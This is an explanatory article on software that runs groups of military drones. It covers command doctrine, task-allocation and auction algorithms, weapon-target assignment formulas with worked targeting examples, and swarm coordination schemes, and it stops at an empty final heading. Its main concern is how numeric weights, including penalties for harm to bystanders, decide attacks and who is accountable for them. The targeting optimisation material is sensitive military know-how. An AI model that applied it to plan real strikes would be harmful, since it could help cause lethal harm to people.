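# Mission-level autonomy over groups of drones, and whether it amounts to command authority

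## What it means for software to run a group of drones

Mission-level autonomy is the ability of software to take an order meant for a group of drones, turn it into tasks, routes and target assignments, and revise them during the mission. Software that does this is a group controller. It may run on a single computer, either on the ground or aboard one of the vehicles, or be distributed across all the vehicles. A drone here is any uncrewed vehicle, whether it flies, drives or sails, and a drone group is several drones working on one mission under shared coordination.

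The first armed drones to become widely known were American Predators, each flown remotely by a pilot and a sensor operator. A group controller instead lets one person direct many vehicles, and the group can carry on when it loses some of them or when jamming cuts the radio link home. Armed forces have begun to reorganise around this idea. In the autumn of 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on the guidance that followed two months later.

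In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. NATO's air doctrine of February 2026, *AJP-3.3*, also states that there is no international agreement on the term.

### Eight drones and ninety minutes

An imaginary mission uses eight drones: two scouts, one jammer to disrupt enemy radar, one relay to pass on radio messages, and four strike drones. A human commander orders the group to find and destroy air-defence launchers in a 10 km by 10 km area within 90 minutes. Nobody knows how many launchers there are or where they are. This mix of drones is plausible, since *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020) describes groups in which some drones sense, some attack, some keep the radio links open and some only draw fire.

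An invented example shows why such a mission needs constant replanning. Suppose each scout flies at 100 km/h and its sensors sweep a strip 500 m wide. Each then searches 50 square kilometres an hour, so the two together finish the square in an hour (ignoring turns), which leaves half an hour to deal with whatever they find last. If the enemy shoots down one scout after 20 minutes, the pair will have covered about 33 square kilometres. The survivor would need 80 more minutes to search the remaining 67, but only 70 are left, so about 8 square kilometres will go unsearched unless the plan changes. A strike drone could use its battery to search instead of attack, the surviving scout could fly higher and see a wider strip less clearly, or the group could skip the corner where launchers seem least likely. If every drone had a pilot, people would discuss these options and choose one. A group controller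 can choose and issue new routes before anyone on the ground has finished reading the alert.

### Flying, running a group, directing a campaign

That choice lies between two other levels of decision.

Flight autonomy, the level below mission-level autonomy, is software that keeps a single vehicle stable, holds its course and avoids obstacles such as trees. Even hobby drones have it. It corrects motors and control surfaces many times a second without taking the purpose of the flight into account.

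The level above it is the direction of a campaign, which *AJP-3*, NATO's keystone doctrine for joint operations, defines as a set of military operations that serves a strategic objective. Someone at this level has decided that the launchers matter, that this square is the place to look for them, and that they are worth eight drones. These decisions are made over days or months, and they take into account political limits that no drone's sensors can detect.

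Running the group is the middle level, and it takes place over minutes and hours. It has no exact counterpart in military doctrine. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), sets out the standard scheme, in which strategic command turns political aims into military objectives, operational command turns those objectives into concrete tasks, and tactical command directs the specific use of forces. A campaign belongs to the operational level. Flying one drone and running eight both fall under the tactical level, and there has been little reason to treat them as two stages of the same technology. In a force of people, handling your own vehicle is a skill, but directing the others is a job given to someone with a rank.

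A force's size is a poor guide to its level, though. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli point out that Russian doctrine sorts levels by the scope of the mission, so a brigade, usually tactical, can count as a strategic asset if the outcome of the war depends on it. By the same reasoning, a group of eight drones that opens a gap in an air defence may matter to the whole campaign, even though its controller acts only within the square.

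### From one order to eight flight paths

When Ekelhof and Persi Paoli wrote about military swarms, they could find them only in development and testing. They divide the path from person to machine into command (what orders people give), control (how the orders become tasks for particular robots) and coordination (how the robots carry out the tasks together). Real products draw the boundaries in different places, but the work is much the same.

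The order must be in a form the software can process. According to UNIDIR's *Robotic Swarms*, a short brief drawn from the same research, a person usually picks a behaviour from a stored library, states a goal and leaves the details to the machines, or gives them a specific plan. Limits of time and space apply in every case. For the launcher hunt, the commander draws the square on a map, enters the 90 minutes and loads a target profile, which contains the sensor features that the software treats as signs of a permitted target.

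Then the scouts fly, and perception software turns raw images and radio signals into detections. A detection gives only an object's type, its position and the probability that it is a launcher. One scout reports a launcher near a barn with 70 per cent confidence. The other, from the far side, reports a truck 40 metres away.

The next part of the software maintains the shared picture. It merges detections from different drones into a single map, which requires determining whether two detections are of the same vehicle or of two different ones. It also tracks how much battery each drone has, which drones are still armed, and which have stopped communicating. *The calm before the swarm*, a primer on swarming technology, notes that pooling sensor data also reduces the effect of each drone's measurement errors. The shared picture is therefore usually better than any one drone's view, but if the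 software mistakes two vehicles for one, the error can mislead all eight drones at once.

Planning software uses that picture to break the goal into a sequence of smaller steps. The first is to send a scout for a second look at the barn. If the scout confirms a launcher, the next steps are to switch on the jammer, bring in a strike drone from the south, and keep a scout near enough to see the result. Task allocation software then assigns a drone to each step. Finally, flight control sends each drone its waypoints, and the drone's autopilot flies them.

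The process then starts again because the strike has changed the situation, a drone has failed, or a new signal has appeared. This repetition distinguishes a group controller from a planning tool that an officer uses before take-off.

Most of the hardware is ordinary. According to *The calm before the swarm*, each vehicle carries position sensors, a radio, a processor, motors, a power source and a payload. Phones and consumer drones have made most of these parts cheap. The hard part is making everything work together. Engineers can build a control system that keeps one machine steady, but such systems tend to become unstable in large groups, and the delays and errors of real sensors and radios make this worse. A group that behaves well in simulation may therefore not do so in real flight.

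### What is and is not a swarm

Press reports call almost any cluster of drones a swarm. UNIDIR notes that the term has no agreed definition, and uses it to mean robots that coordinate their actions towards a common goal. Two robots are enough to meet that definition. Under Kallenborn's more precise test, drones are a swarm only if they change their own behaviour based on communication with one another. If people coordinate everything, either live or by programming it in advance, Kallenborn calls them "drones en masse".

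A practical way to apply the test is to remove one drone in mid-flight and watch the rest. In a salvo, where every drone or missile leaves with its own coordinates, the others fly on and one target is not hit. *The calm before the swarm* classes a well-known attack on a Russian base in Syria as a salvo, because several small drones flew at the base at the same time but did not coordinate. In a light show, where a designer has computed every path beforehand, the picture has a dark spot. When each drone has its own pilot, the other pilots may well react, but they do the coordinating, in their heads and by radio. In a swarm, the remaining drones close the gap themselves.

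Kallenborn's own example, the drone display at the 2018 Winter Olympics, fits the test badly. About a thousand drones formed the Olympic rings and a snowboarder, but drones can fly a choreographed show without communicating with each other. A better example is Perdix, an American test made public in January 2017, in which fighter jets released 103 small unarmed drones that then manoeuvred together. The primer *The calm before the swarm* rates it as perhaps the most convincing demonstration at the time of writing. It is more cautious about an Indian army display of 75 drones, because outsiders could not tell how much of the behaviour was scripted and the targets stood still in the open. Film of drones in flight rarely shows whether they are adjusting to one another.

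The difference has consequences in combat. An enemy can attack the radio traffic between the members of a swarm, or exploit flaws in its algorithms. Pre-programmed drones offer neither opening, as Kallenborn notes, although human attention limits how many of them people can coordinate and how complicated their behaviour can be. (Swarming as a tactic, striking from all sides and dispersing again, is far older than drones. Kallenborn's example is the Mongol horse archers.)

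The launcher hunt is a borderline case of a swarm. Its drones share information and adjust, which meets Kallenborn's definition. *The calm before the swarm* also requires members to be largely interchangeable, but this group has only one relay and one jammer, and no other drone can replace either. If one computer on the ground gave each drone its task individually, some writers would not call the group a swarm at all. The label hardly matters for mission-level autonomy, because software would still be assigning the tasks.

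### Command, control and permission to use force

Military doctrine defines "command" narrowly. In *AJP-3* it is the "authority vested in a member of the armed forces" to direct, coordinate and control military forces. American usage is similar, treating command as the authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment. Both definitions concern a person's standing and don't mention skill or the quality of decisions.

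In *AJP-3*, control is also an authority, but a smaller one. A commander exercises it over part of the activities of other organisations, and it includes responsibility for implementing orders. Engineers use the same word for a mechanism. When they say that an algorithm controls a group, they mean that its outputs determine what the drones do, without implying anything about anyone's legal position. Much of the confusion about drones and command starts with this double meaning.

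Doctrine also allows an officer to hold only part of command. An officer with operational command may assign missions to subordinate commanders and reassign forces. An officer with operational control may direct forces on specific missions, usually within limits of function, time or place, but may not split up a unit and employ its parts separately. For air operations, NATO prefers centralised control and decentralised execution, in which one commander keeps the authority to direct the whole effort and people nearer the action receive enough authority to use opportunities as they arise. On paper, that delegated authority always goes to a subordinate commander. NATO's policy on weapons with artificial intelligence also requires clear human responsibility for their operation.

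Engagement authority, the power to permit the use of force against a particular target, is narrower still. In American doctrine, where the term comes from air and missile defence, a joint force commander holds it and may delegate it to a subordinate commander. The officer who sends the eight drones into the square may lack it, or may have it for launchers but not for the command truck parked beside them.

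Two informal phrases describe how a person exercises this power over a machine. A person is "in the loop" if the machine needs that person's approval before each attack, and "on the loop" if the machine proceeds by itself while the person watches and can stop it. A third arrangement is permission given in advance. *The calm before the swarm* describes the designer's choice as one between requesting permission each time and having advance permission for any action that meets set criteria, with mixtures in between. Under advance permission, a person has in a sense approved the attack, but before anyone knew which vehicle it would hit. A single mission can combine all three arrangements. A supervisor might approve every strike, watch the routes without approving them, and have settled the use of the jammer before take-off.

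### Six decisions

If the commander gave the same order to a lieutenant with eight crewed vehicles, the lieutenant would have to make six kinds of decision. These provide a standard for assessing any group controller.

| Decision | What it involves in the launcher hunt |
|---|---|
| Intermediate goals | Search the whole square first, or attack the first launcher at once and alert the others |
| Division of tasks | Which strike drone takes which launcher, and whether one of them should replace the lost scout |
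| Timing | When the jammer switches on, and whether strikes arrive together or in turn |
| Acceptable losses and risks | Whether to send the only relay within a launcher's range, and how much danger to people near the barn is too much |
| Use of force on a given target | Whether this vehicle, here and now, may be attacked |
| When to stop | Whether to break off with two strike drones left, or when civilian traffic enters the square |

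For each of the six, a person can set the answer before launch, approve it during the mission, or leave it to the software. Two systems advertised in the same way may differ on all six.

Public argument about autonomous weapons concentrates on the fifth row and pays less attention to the fourth and sixth, though armed forces handle those with some care. Under *AJP-3*, the commander of a joint force sets its attitude to risk, meaning how much risk and what kind the force may take. The options for dealing with a risk include cancelling an activity already in progress, accepting more danger to pursue an opportunity, and referring the decision to accept the danger to a higher level of command. Someone is responsible for each of these decisions. In a group controller, the acceptable risk may be set by a number in a settings file, such as how many drones a launcher is worth, and it's not always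 obvious who chose that number.

Whether this amounts to command depends partly on which half of the definition matters more. If command is a standing that only a member of the armed forces can have, software cannot hold it, however much of the work it does. There is a precedent in staff officers, who analyse, recommend and often exercise control on a commander's behalf while the command remains the commander's. But the definition also describes an activity, the direction and coordination of forces, and a group controller does much of that. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli add that a decision at one link of the military chain limits the choices at the next, so whoever prepares the options shapes the outcome even without formally approving it.

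It is also unclear whether autonomy in a weapon becomes the kind of authority a commander holds when software controls a group, at some other point, or not at all. A single missile that selects its own target involves the fifth decision but no group, while a group of unarmed survey drones involves the other five decisions but no use of force.

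## How software divides tasks among drones

Task allocation determines which drone does which task, using the same mathematics that matches workers with jobs and airline crews with flights. The software scores each possible pairing and looks for the combination with the best total. Some of these searches take a millisecond, while others are too large for any computer to finish. In both cases, the resulting plan is best only according to the scores, which have to come from outside the search.

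### Scores and classes of problem

*A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems* (Gerkey and Matarić, 2004) supplied a widely used classification of task allocation problems. It starts from utility, a single number for each pairing of a robot with a task. Utility equals the expected quality of the work minus its expected cost, or zero if the robot cannot do the task or the cost exceeds the quality. A robot that would do a task with quality 20 at cost 10 therefore has the same utility for it as one that would do it with quality 15 at cost 5.

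Everything that matters has to fit on this one scale. For a strike drone, quality might be the chance of destroying a launcher, and cost might combine battery charge with the risk of losing the drone. Somebody has to decide how much cost a given gain in quality justifies. Gerkey and Matarić warn that if the calculation leaves out something that affects the real result, the consequences can be "detrimental, if not catastrophic".

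Their classification depends on whether a robot can do one task at a time or several, whether a task needs one robot or several, and whether the software assigns tasks only for the present or also schedules later ones. These three distinctions give eight classes of problem, and the launcher hunt contains examples of most of them. Many of the classes are NP-hard, which means that every known method for solving them exactly can take impractically long as the cases get larger.

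| Problem | Example in the launcher hunt | Exact solution |
|---|---|---|
| One drone per task, one task per drone, present only | Each strike drone takes a different launcher | Easy |
| The same, with later tasks scheduled too | Each scout searches several strips in sequence | NP-hard |
| Tasks that need several drones | A scout, the jammer and a strike drone attack together | NP-hard |
| Drones that do several tasks at once | The relay passes on messages and listens for radar | NP-hard |

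The easy case is the one-to-one assignment problem. The software looks for the assignment that maximises

$$U=\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\alpha_{ij}\,U_{ij}\,w_j$$

where $U_{ij}$ is the utility of robot $i$ for task $j$, $w_j$ is the priority of the task, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is 1 if the robot gets the task and 0 if it does not. No robot may have two tasks, and no task two robots. The Hungarian method, which dates from 1955, finds the exact optimum. Gerkey and Matarić ran it on a 700 MHz processor, and it matched 300 robots with 300 tasks in under a second. The priorities $w_j$ are inputs, so a faster computer does nothing to improve them.

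Many robot systems use a simpler greedy method, which repeatedly picks the highest-scoring pairing still available. Suppose two strike drones are to be assigned to two launchers, one in the north and one in the south. The first drone scores 9 for the northern launcher and 6 for the southern one, and the second scores 8 and 3. The greedy method sends the first drone north, which leaves the second to go south, for a total of 12. The opposite assignment scores 14. In one-to-one problems the greedy total is never less than half the optimum, and Gerkey and Matarić report anecdotal evidence that it is usually much better.

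The guarantee is weaker when tasks arrive one at a time and the software is not allowed to reassign a drone that already has one. Greedy assignment then achieves at least a third of what would be possible with perfect foresight, and no other method can guarantee more without a forecast of future tasks. This is a strong argument for letting a group controller reassign drones in flight.

The classification also assumes that tasks are independent, as *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation* points out in proposing a broader classification. In the launcher hunt, tasks often depend on one another. A strike is worth more if the jammer is already working, and a scout's second look is worth little once another drone has destroyed the target.

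### Auctions and bundles

An auction can also solve the one-to-one problem. A bid is only a number that a drone's software calculates and transmits. Every task starts at a price of zero, and each drone bids for the task with the largest difference between score and price. In the example with two launchers, both drones bid for the northern one, so its price rises. The first drone would lose 3 points by switching to the southern launcher, while the second would lose 5. Once the price passes 3, the first drone switches, each launcher has one bidder, and the auction ends with the better total of 14. Gerkey and Matarić set out the proof that such an equilibrium is optimal. Smaller price steps make the auction slower.

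They also point out that this market assumes a reserve price of zero for every task, so doing a task always counts as better than leaving it undone, however poor the expected result. That may be harmless when the task is to map a building, but in a group of strike drones it means that any attack with a positive score ranks above holding fire.

*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) presents the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which uses no auctioneer and lets each drone take on a series of tasks. The algorithm alternates between two phases.

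In the first phase, every drone builds an ordered list of tasks, called a bundle. It repeatedly adds the task that would most increase its own score, given the tasks already in the bundle, until the bundle is full. The increase is its bid for that task. It skips any task for which it has a record of a higher bid.

In the second phase, neighbouring drones exchange records of the highest bid for each task, which drone made it and how recent the information is. A drone that finds a higher bid than its own gives up the task. It also gives up every task it added afterwards, because it scored those tasks on the assumption that it would also do the earlier one. Then it builds its bundle again, and the two phases repeat until nothing changes.

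Suppose the surviving scout in the launcher hunt has bid 9 for searching a quarry, 7 for a ridge and 4 for an orchard, in that order. A strike drone with a full battery then bids 10 for the quarry. The scout drops all three tasks and recalculates its bids. It may well win back the ridge with a higher bid than before, because it can now fly there directly.

Choi and colleagues proved that the drones will settle on an assignment in which no two of them hold the same task, and that its total score will be at least half the best possible. The proof assumes diminishing returns, meaning that the score a task adds to a bundle never rises as the bundle gains other tasks. The guarantee about the score also assumes accurate information. If the drones have inconsistent information, they can still reach an assignment without conflicts, but it may not be a good one.

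The diminishing-returns condition can fail in ordinary missions. Suppose two strips in a far corner are each worth 8 to search, and the flight there subtracts 6 from the score. The first strip adds only 2 to the bundle, but once the drone is going there, the second adds almost 8. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) adjusts, or "warps", bids based on scores that break the condition in a similar way, so that the participants can still reach agreement. But the stopping rule took so much computing time that agreement would have come too late for the period it was meant to schedule.

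When one task depends on another, the software must also decide whether a drone can bid for its task before the supporting task is taken. *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions*, by Whitten, Choi and colleagues, extended the bundle algorithm with "optimistic" and "pessimistic" bidding. An optimistic strike drone would bid for a launcher assuming that the jammer will take the supporting task, while a pessimistic one would wait until the jammer had taken it. A human commander would recognise the choice between the two as a choice about risk.

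The bundle algorithm remains a common baseline. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) faults it for treating tasks as independent and has robots bid for groups of neighbouring tasks instead. *Varying Bundle Size Reactive Multi-Task Assignment using Selective Cost Estimation* (2026) uses a partly centralized method in which each robot estimates its own costs but a central program assigns the tasks.

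Much recent work concerns missions that change while under way, which *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) calls a primary difficulty. Software usually handles the loss of a drone simply, as in *Dynamic real-time multi-UAV cooperative mission planning method under multiple constraints* (2025), where a damaged drone immediately releases its current task and the software reassigns its unfinished tasks to the others according to set rules. In *Market-Based Replanning for Safety-Critical UAV Swarms in Search and Rescue Missions*, Giacomossi, Haglund and colleagues (2026) simulated eight drones that bid to search the sectors of a grid, with bids weighted by distance. With a quarter of the group degraded, the mission still succeeded 93 per cent of the time.

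Most of this research is about rescue or delivery, and the scoring is designed for those missions. In *CC-OPI* (2026), for example, the drones carry medicine and food to trapped people, and a delivery counts only if the drone arrives before a fixed deadline. A sensible score for combat would include different factors. Sending the nearest replacement is reasonable when a drone's motor fails, but if the enemy has just shot the drone down, a bid based on distance alone sends the replacement into the same fire.

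### Weapons and targets

Pairing weapons with targets has a mathematics of its own, because several weapons can go to one target and each extra one matters less. At Lockheed, denBroeder, Ellison and Emerling (1959), in *On Optimum Target Assignments*, were already working on how to maximise the expected value of the targets destroyed. The modern version usually minimises what survives:

$$\min \sum_{j} V_j \prod_{i}(1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

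Here $V_j$ is the value of target $j$, $p_{ij}$ is the probability that weapon $i$ destroys target $j$, and $x_{ij}$ is 1 if the software sends weapon $i$ to target $j$ and 0 otherwise. The formula multiplies each target's value by the probability that the target survives every weapon sent to it, then adds up the results. The standard version also requires every weapon to have a target.

The general problem of assigning weapons to targets is NP-complete, a result that Hosein and Athans (1990), in *Preferential Defense Strategies. Part I*, credit to Lloyd and Witsenhausen. Hosein and Athans concluded from this that finding the optimum essentially requires checking every possibility, which was too pessimistic about typical cases. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, assigned 400 weapons to 400 targets in about half a second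 on an ordinary desktop processor. A case with 10,000 of each took about three minutes.

Their fastest method, which builds on work by Bertsimas and colleagues, treats each set of weapons that could go to a target as a package. With four drones there are 15 packages per target, but with 400 there are far too many to list. The program therefore starts with a few promising packages, finds the best combination of those, and adds a new package only if it could improve the total. Having more weapons than targets makes the search harder. With 5,000 targets, the program took 22 seconds to assign 5,000 weapons but almost 20 minutes to assign 7,500.

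None of this is a serious obstacle for a group of eight drones. Hosein and Athans also show that a greedy method gives the exact optimum whenever all the weapons are interchangeable and each additional weapon sent to a target adds less than the one before. The next example meets both conditions.

### Four drones and three targets

Each of the four strike drones in the launcher hunt can attack once, with a 0.6 probability of destroying its target. The scouts have found launcher A, launcher B and a truck, whose values in the software are 10, 6 and 3 respectively.

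The first drone sent to A removes 0.6 × 10 = 6 points of expected value and leaves 4. A second drone removes 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. The other figures are calculated the same way.

| Target | Value | Gain from first drone | Gain from second | Gain from third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher A | 10 | 6.00 | 2.40 | 0.96 |
| Launcher B | 6 | 3.60 | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| Truck | 3 | 1.80 | 0.72 | 0.29 |

The four largest gains are 6, 3.6, 2.4 and 1.8. The best plan therefore sends two drones to A, one to B and one to the truck, and removes 13.8 of the 19 points. The next-best plan sends the fourth drone to B instead of the truck and removes 13.44 points.

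The software includes the truck in the plan only because 1.8 is more than 1.44. For a truck of value $v$, it would do so only if 0.6$v$ exceeded 1.44, that is, if $v$ was above 2.4. An analyst who rated the truck at 2 instead of 3 would have kept it out of the plan, and might not have known that the rating would decide whether it was attacked.

Now suppose there may be bystanders near the truck, and the software subtracts a penalty for each drone it sends there. The software does not attack the truck if the penalty is above 0.36 (1.8 minus 1.44). If the penalty is the chance of harming a bystander multiplied by a weight for that harm, and the chance is 5 per cent, the weight has to exceed 7.2. For launcher A, the penalty would have to exceed 5.28 before the software stopped attacking it. These figures are a judgement of how much danger to other people each target is worth. In a crewed unit,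 whoever has engagement authority makes that judgement.

The penalty for using a drone works in a similar way. At a penalty of zero, the software uses all four drones. At 2, it holds back the fourth, which would add only 1.8 points. At 2.5, it also withdraws the second drone from A, and the chance that A survives rises from 16 to 40 per cent. The penalty therefore determines both what losses are acceptable and when the group stops attacking.

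A formula that leaves out the cost of a weapon still determines how many weapons are used. Pytlak and colleagues note that their program uses every weapon it has, which nobody would do in practice, for economic reasons. In one test with 40 weapons and 20 targets, an average of about half a target was left after two rounds, along with 13 weapons, and the third round used all 13. They suggest adding the cost of a weapon to the formula.

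The formula also contains less visible judgements. It treats hits as independent, so adding a second drone always raises the calculated chance of success, even if the first missed because of a decoy that would fool both. It adds the targets' values together, although destroying one launcher might open the gap in the air defence that the commander wants and make the other almost irrelevant. If the software multiplies value by the confidence of the identification, a 70 per cent chance that an object is launcher A, worth 10 points, counts as 7. That ranks it above launcher B, which is certain but worth only 6, and the score does not show the 30 per cent chance of attacking something else.

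By choosing what to value, a programmer takes a position on whom to protect. In defence against missiles, Hosein and Athans distinguish between valuing the incoming missiles and valuing the places they threaten. The aim of the first approach is to shoot down as many dangerous missiles as possible, while the second may mean abandoning one base completely to save another. In their paper *The Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, the best response to a heavy attack may likewise leave low-valued places undefended.

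### Who sets the weights

These numbers correspond closely to some of the six decisions. Target values set priorities, penalties set the acceptable danger to other people, and the price of a drone sets the acceptable losses. Even when a person must approve the attack, the numbers together determine which target the software proposes.

People far removed from the mission may choose the weights. Clare, Cummings and colleagues observe in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* that planning software for uncrewed vehicles typically considers only the variables its designers identified at the outset, with fixed weights. A designer may have chosen a default weight to make a simulation behave well. Staff officers may replace it when they prepare the mission, or leave it because they don't know it exists.

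An operator could also change the weights during the mission. *Mixed-initiative strategies for real-time scheduling of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Macbeth and Cummings, 2012) describes experiments in which people adjusted the objective function, the formula that the software optimises, while the software was scheduling several vehicles. This lets the operator influence priorities without deciding every route.

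The operator's choice would be much clearer if the display showed, as well as the weights, the runner-up plan and which number separated it from the winner. In the worked example, an operator who sees only the recommended plan cannot tell that a plan without the truck scored 13.44 against 13.8, less than 3 per cent lower. Most people would want to know that before approving the attack. An approximate method might even choose between the two plans by accident. One that Pytlak and colleagues tested missed the best score by about 1 per cent in a case with 40 weapons and 20 targets.

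### Priorities fixed by staff officers

One reply is that none of this is new. Staff officers already rank targets before an operation, a commander approves the list, and the people who carry out the attacks follow it. Software that follows the same list has no more authority than they do. It may even be easier to supervise than a lieutenant, since its trade-offs are written down and a staff can run the same settings through a thousand simulated missions before launch.

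The reply is largely right about a single salvo against known targets, but a list normally gives only the order of importance, while the formula needs a numerical value for each target. A truck may rank third, after the launchers, whether its value is 3 or 2, but the software attacks it only if the value is 3. Someone has to set these values, and approval of the ranking doesn't cover them.

Replanning in flight is harder to reconcile with the reply, but there are good reasons to do it. Pytlak and colleagues compared firing everything at once with firing in three rounds and checking the results after each. At each round, their program counted the surviving targets and remaining weapons, planned all the remaining rounds, and carried out only the next one. With 400 weapons and 400 targets, firing in three rounds roughly halved the total value of the surviving targets. About 40 targets survived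 under either approach, but those that survived three rounds were less valuable. Each target's value stayed the same from round to round.

Fixed values can produce a different decision once the situation changes. Suppose the staff set a penalty of 0.5 for attacking the truck. At launch, attacking the truck is worth 1.3 (1.8 minus 0.5), but a second drone on B adds 1.44, so the software assigns two drones to A, two to B and none to the truck. The first drone then destroys A, which frees the second drone assigned to A. Sending that drone to B as a third would add only 0.58, while attacking the truck is still worth 1.3, so the software sends it to the truck.

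Nobody has changed a priority, and the truck is no more dangerous than it was at launch. The penalty protected the truck only while the drones had better tasks. To protect it in all circumstances, the staff would have needed a penalty of at least 1.8 or a ban. A separate penalty of 1.4 for each drone used would also have held the free drone back without changing the original plan. Staff could find such cases by simulation, but only if they thought to test what happens after an early success.

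A lieutenant with a spare vehicle might also choose to attack the truck, but could ask why the original plan had left it alone and would have to answer for the new decision. The group controller bases its choice only on the 0.5. If the commander approved only the launch plan, that approval covered attacks on two launchers, and the attack on the truck follows from a number that the staff chose while comparing different options. Requiring fresh approval whenever a new plan adds a target would return that decision to a person, but would lose some of the speed for which armed forces want replanning.

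## One controller, a chain of leaders, or no leader

A person can approve a new plan only if it exists somewhere before the drones carry it out, and some groups never have such a plan. In *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II*, Scharre (2014) distinguished four forms of coordination, from most to least centralised: central control, hierarchy, consensus and emergent coordination. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger then at the Center for a New American Security think tank, compared their strengths in a shorter article, *Commanding the Swarm* (2015).

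| Form | Where the plan exists | What must be transmitted | What a failure does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | In one computer | Sensor data to the computer, and a separate task back to each drone | Without the computer the group has no new orders, unless another takes over |
| Hierarchy | In layers, with each leader planning for its own squad | Orders down the chain and reports up it | Without its leader a squad has no new orders, but other squads continue |
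| Consensus | In copies aboard all the drones, which should match | Bids or votes between neighbours | The others take over a lost drone's tasks, but a broken link can leave two drones with the same task |
| Emergent coordination | Nowhere | Little or nothing, if the drones can sense one another | The others close the gap, but a drone that loses sight of them drifts off |

### Links and lost drones

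Central control usually finds a good plan fastest, but it needs the most bandwidth. *Designing for Doctrine Decentralized Execution in Unmanned Swarms* compares it to a light show, in which one system feeds every drone its next step, and objects that this leaves no room for mission-type orders, which state a goal and let subordinates choose the method. Central control also depends on a single controller. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe a remedy in which another drone takes over if the controller fails, such as the one with the lowest tail number or the one flying highest. This works only if the successor has the necessary equipment. Without a recent copy of the shared picture, the successor would have to start the search again.

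In a hierarchical version of the launcher hunt, each scout might direct two strike drones in its half of the square. If the enemy shot down the northern scout, the southern squad would continue the hunt. But each extra layer adds delay. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that a hierarchy works best in small groups.

Consensus, which includes the auctions of the bundle algorithm, has no single point of failure, but it can require a great deal of radio traffic. If every drone exchanges information with every other, a group of $n$ drones has

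$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

possible links. That makes 300 links for 25 drones and 4,950 for 100, so four times as many drones need more than sixteen times as many links. A central computer on the ground would need only 100 links to direct 100 drones. Broadcasting helps, since one transmission can reach everyone in range, but each of the 100 drones still has to process 99 incoming messages per round.

Designers can limit the number of links by letting drones talk only to their neighbours. With six neighbours each, 100 drones use 300 links, the same number as 25 drones that all talk to one another. However, messages take several steps to cross the group, and until they arrive, drones at opposite ends may act on different information.

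A drone that crashes does not announce it. Horaira (2026), in *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims*, simulated a solution modelled on the scent trails of ants. Each drone claims a place in a formation and keeps renewing the claim, which neighbours pass on. If the renewals stop, the claim fades and another drone takes the place. At normal difficulty, the group restored its formation in at least 96 per cent of runs after silently losing half its members. An algorithm related to the bundle algorithm repaired the formation faster when it used the same fading claims, and a central planner with complete information was faster still.

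However, a strike drone that has gone silent may be intact and only out of contact behind a ridge. If its claim to launcher A fades, a second drone will claim the launcher, and both may attack it.

### Three rules and a flock

In emergent coordination, the group does things that appear in none of its instructions. The classic example comes from computer animation. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to animate a flock without drawing a path for every bird, and gave each simulated bird three rules, in order of priority:

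1. Avoid collisions with nearby flockmates.
2. Match their speed and direction.
3. Stay close to them.

None of the rules sets where the flock should go. Suppose the eight drones of the launcher hunt are flying north under these rules when the leading scout swerves east around a radio mast. Its neighbours turn to match it, and then their neighbours do the same. If the matching rule is strong enough, the whole group ends up flying north-east. On a map this would look like a decision to change course. Reynolds noted that real flocks also give a strong impression of central control, although the evidence indicates that each bird responds only to what it perceives around it.

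A group of drones with no leader may not need radio messages. Its members can watch one another or respond to changes others make to their surroundings, as termites do when they build. Scharre points out that jamming communications has no direct effect on such a swarm, and that an enemy cannot disable or hijack all of it by attacking one controller. The drawback is that people cannot necessarily predict its specific actions.

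### From Perdix to ten quadcopters

The Perdix test showed how leaderless coordination changes what people approve. When the US Department of Defense announced the October 2016 test, William Roper, who directed the office behind it, said that every Perdix communicated with every other and that the swarm had no leader. Taken literally, that means 5,253 links among the 103 drones. Roper described the drones as "sharing one distributed brain" and as adapting to each other like swarms in nature. These descriptions differ because a shared brain implies a common plan, which a flock doesn't have.

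According to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, the test planners were first asked for a flight plan for each drone. The drones chose their own paths in the air, so the planners could not provide these plans and had to define a box of airspace instead.

Accounts of newer military tests often leave out how the drones coordinated. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army launches drones from an unmanned ground vehicle in live-fire test* (2026), for instance, reports that several drones carried out an autonomous strike in Germany on 12 November, but not how they worked together.

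*Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which ten quadcopters flew near Bordeaux in April 2025, in gusts of up to 33 km/h. Each drone responded to only two of the others. One setting determined how strongly it turned to match their direction, and another how strongly it turned towards them. The drones formed a loose, disordered cluster when matching was weak and flew in the same direction when it was strong. The group was most sensitive to disturbance in a narrow range between the two. When an intruder drone flew at the group, the ten turned or spread out, and they were flying in the same direction again within about six seconds.

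The experiment also showed why such groups are hard to predict. The sensitive range on the matching scale was 0.05 to 0.075 in simulation but 0.1 to 0.2 outdoors, so a setting of 0.1 that gave orderly flight in simulation put the real drones at the edge of the sensitive range. Verdoucq and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to their simplified model of how the drones fly.

Doubling the simulated group to 20 drones moved the transition to about twice the setting. If the same is true outdoors, a loose group of 20 could start flying in formation after losing half its members, even though nobody had changed the setting. The real drones took about 5 seconds to line up after the setting rose but about 15 to loosen again after it fell, so an operator who orders a group to scatter would need to allow for the delay.

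### Who decided when no drone had a plan

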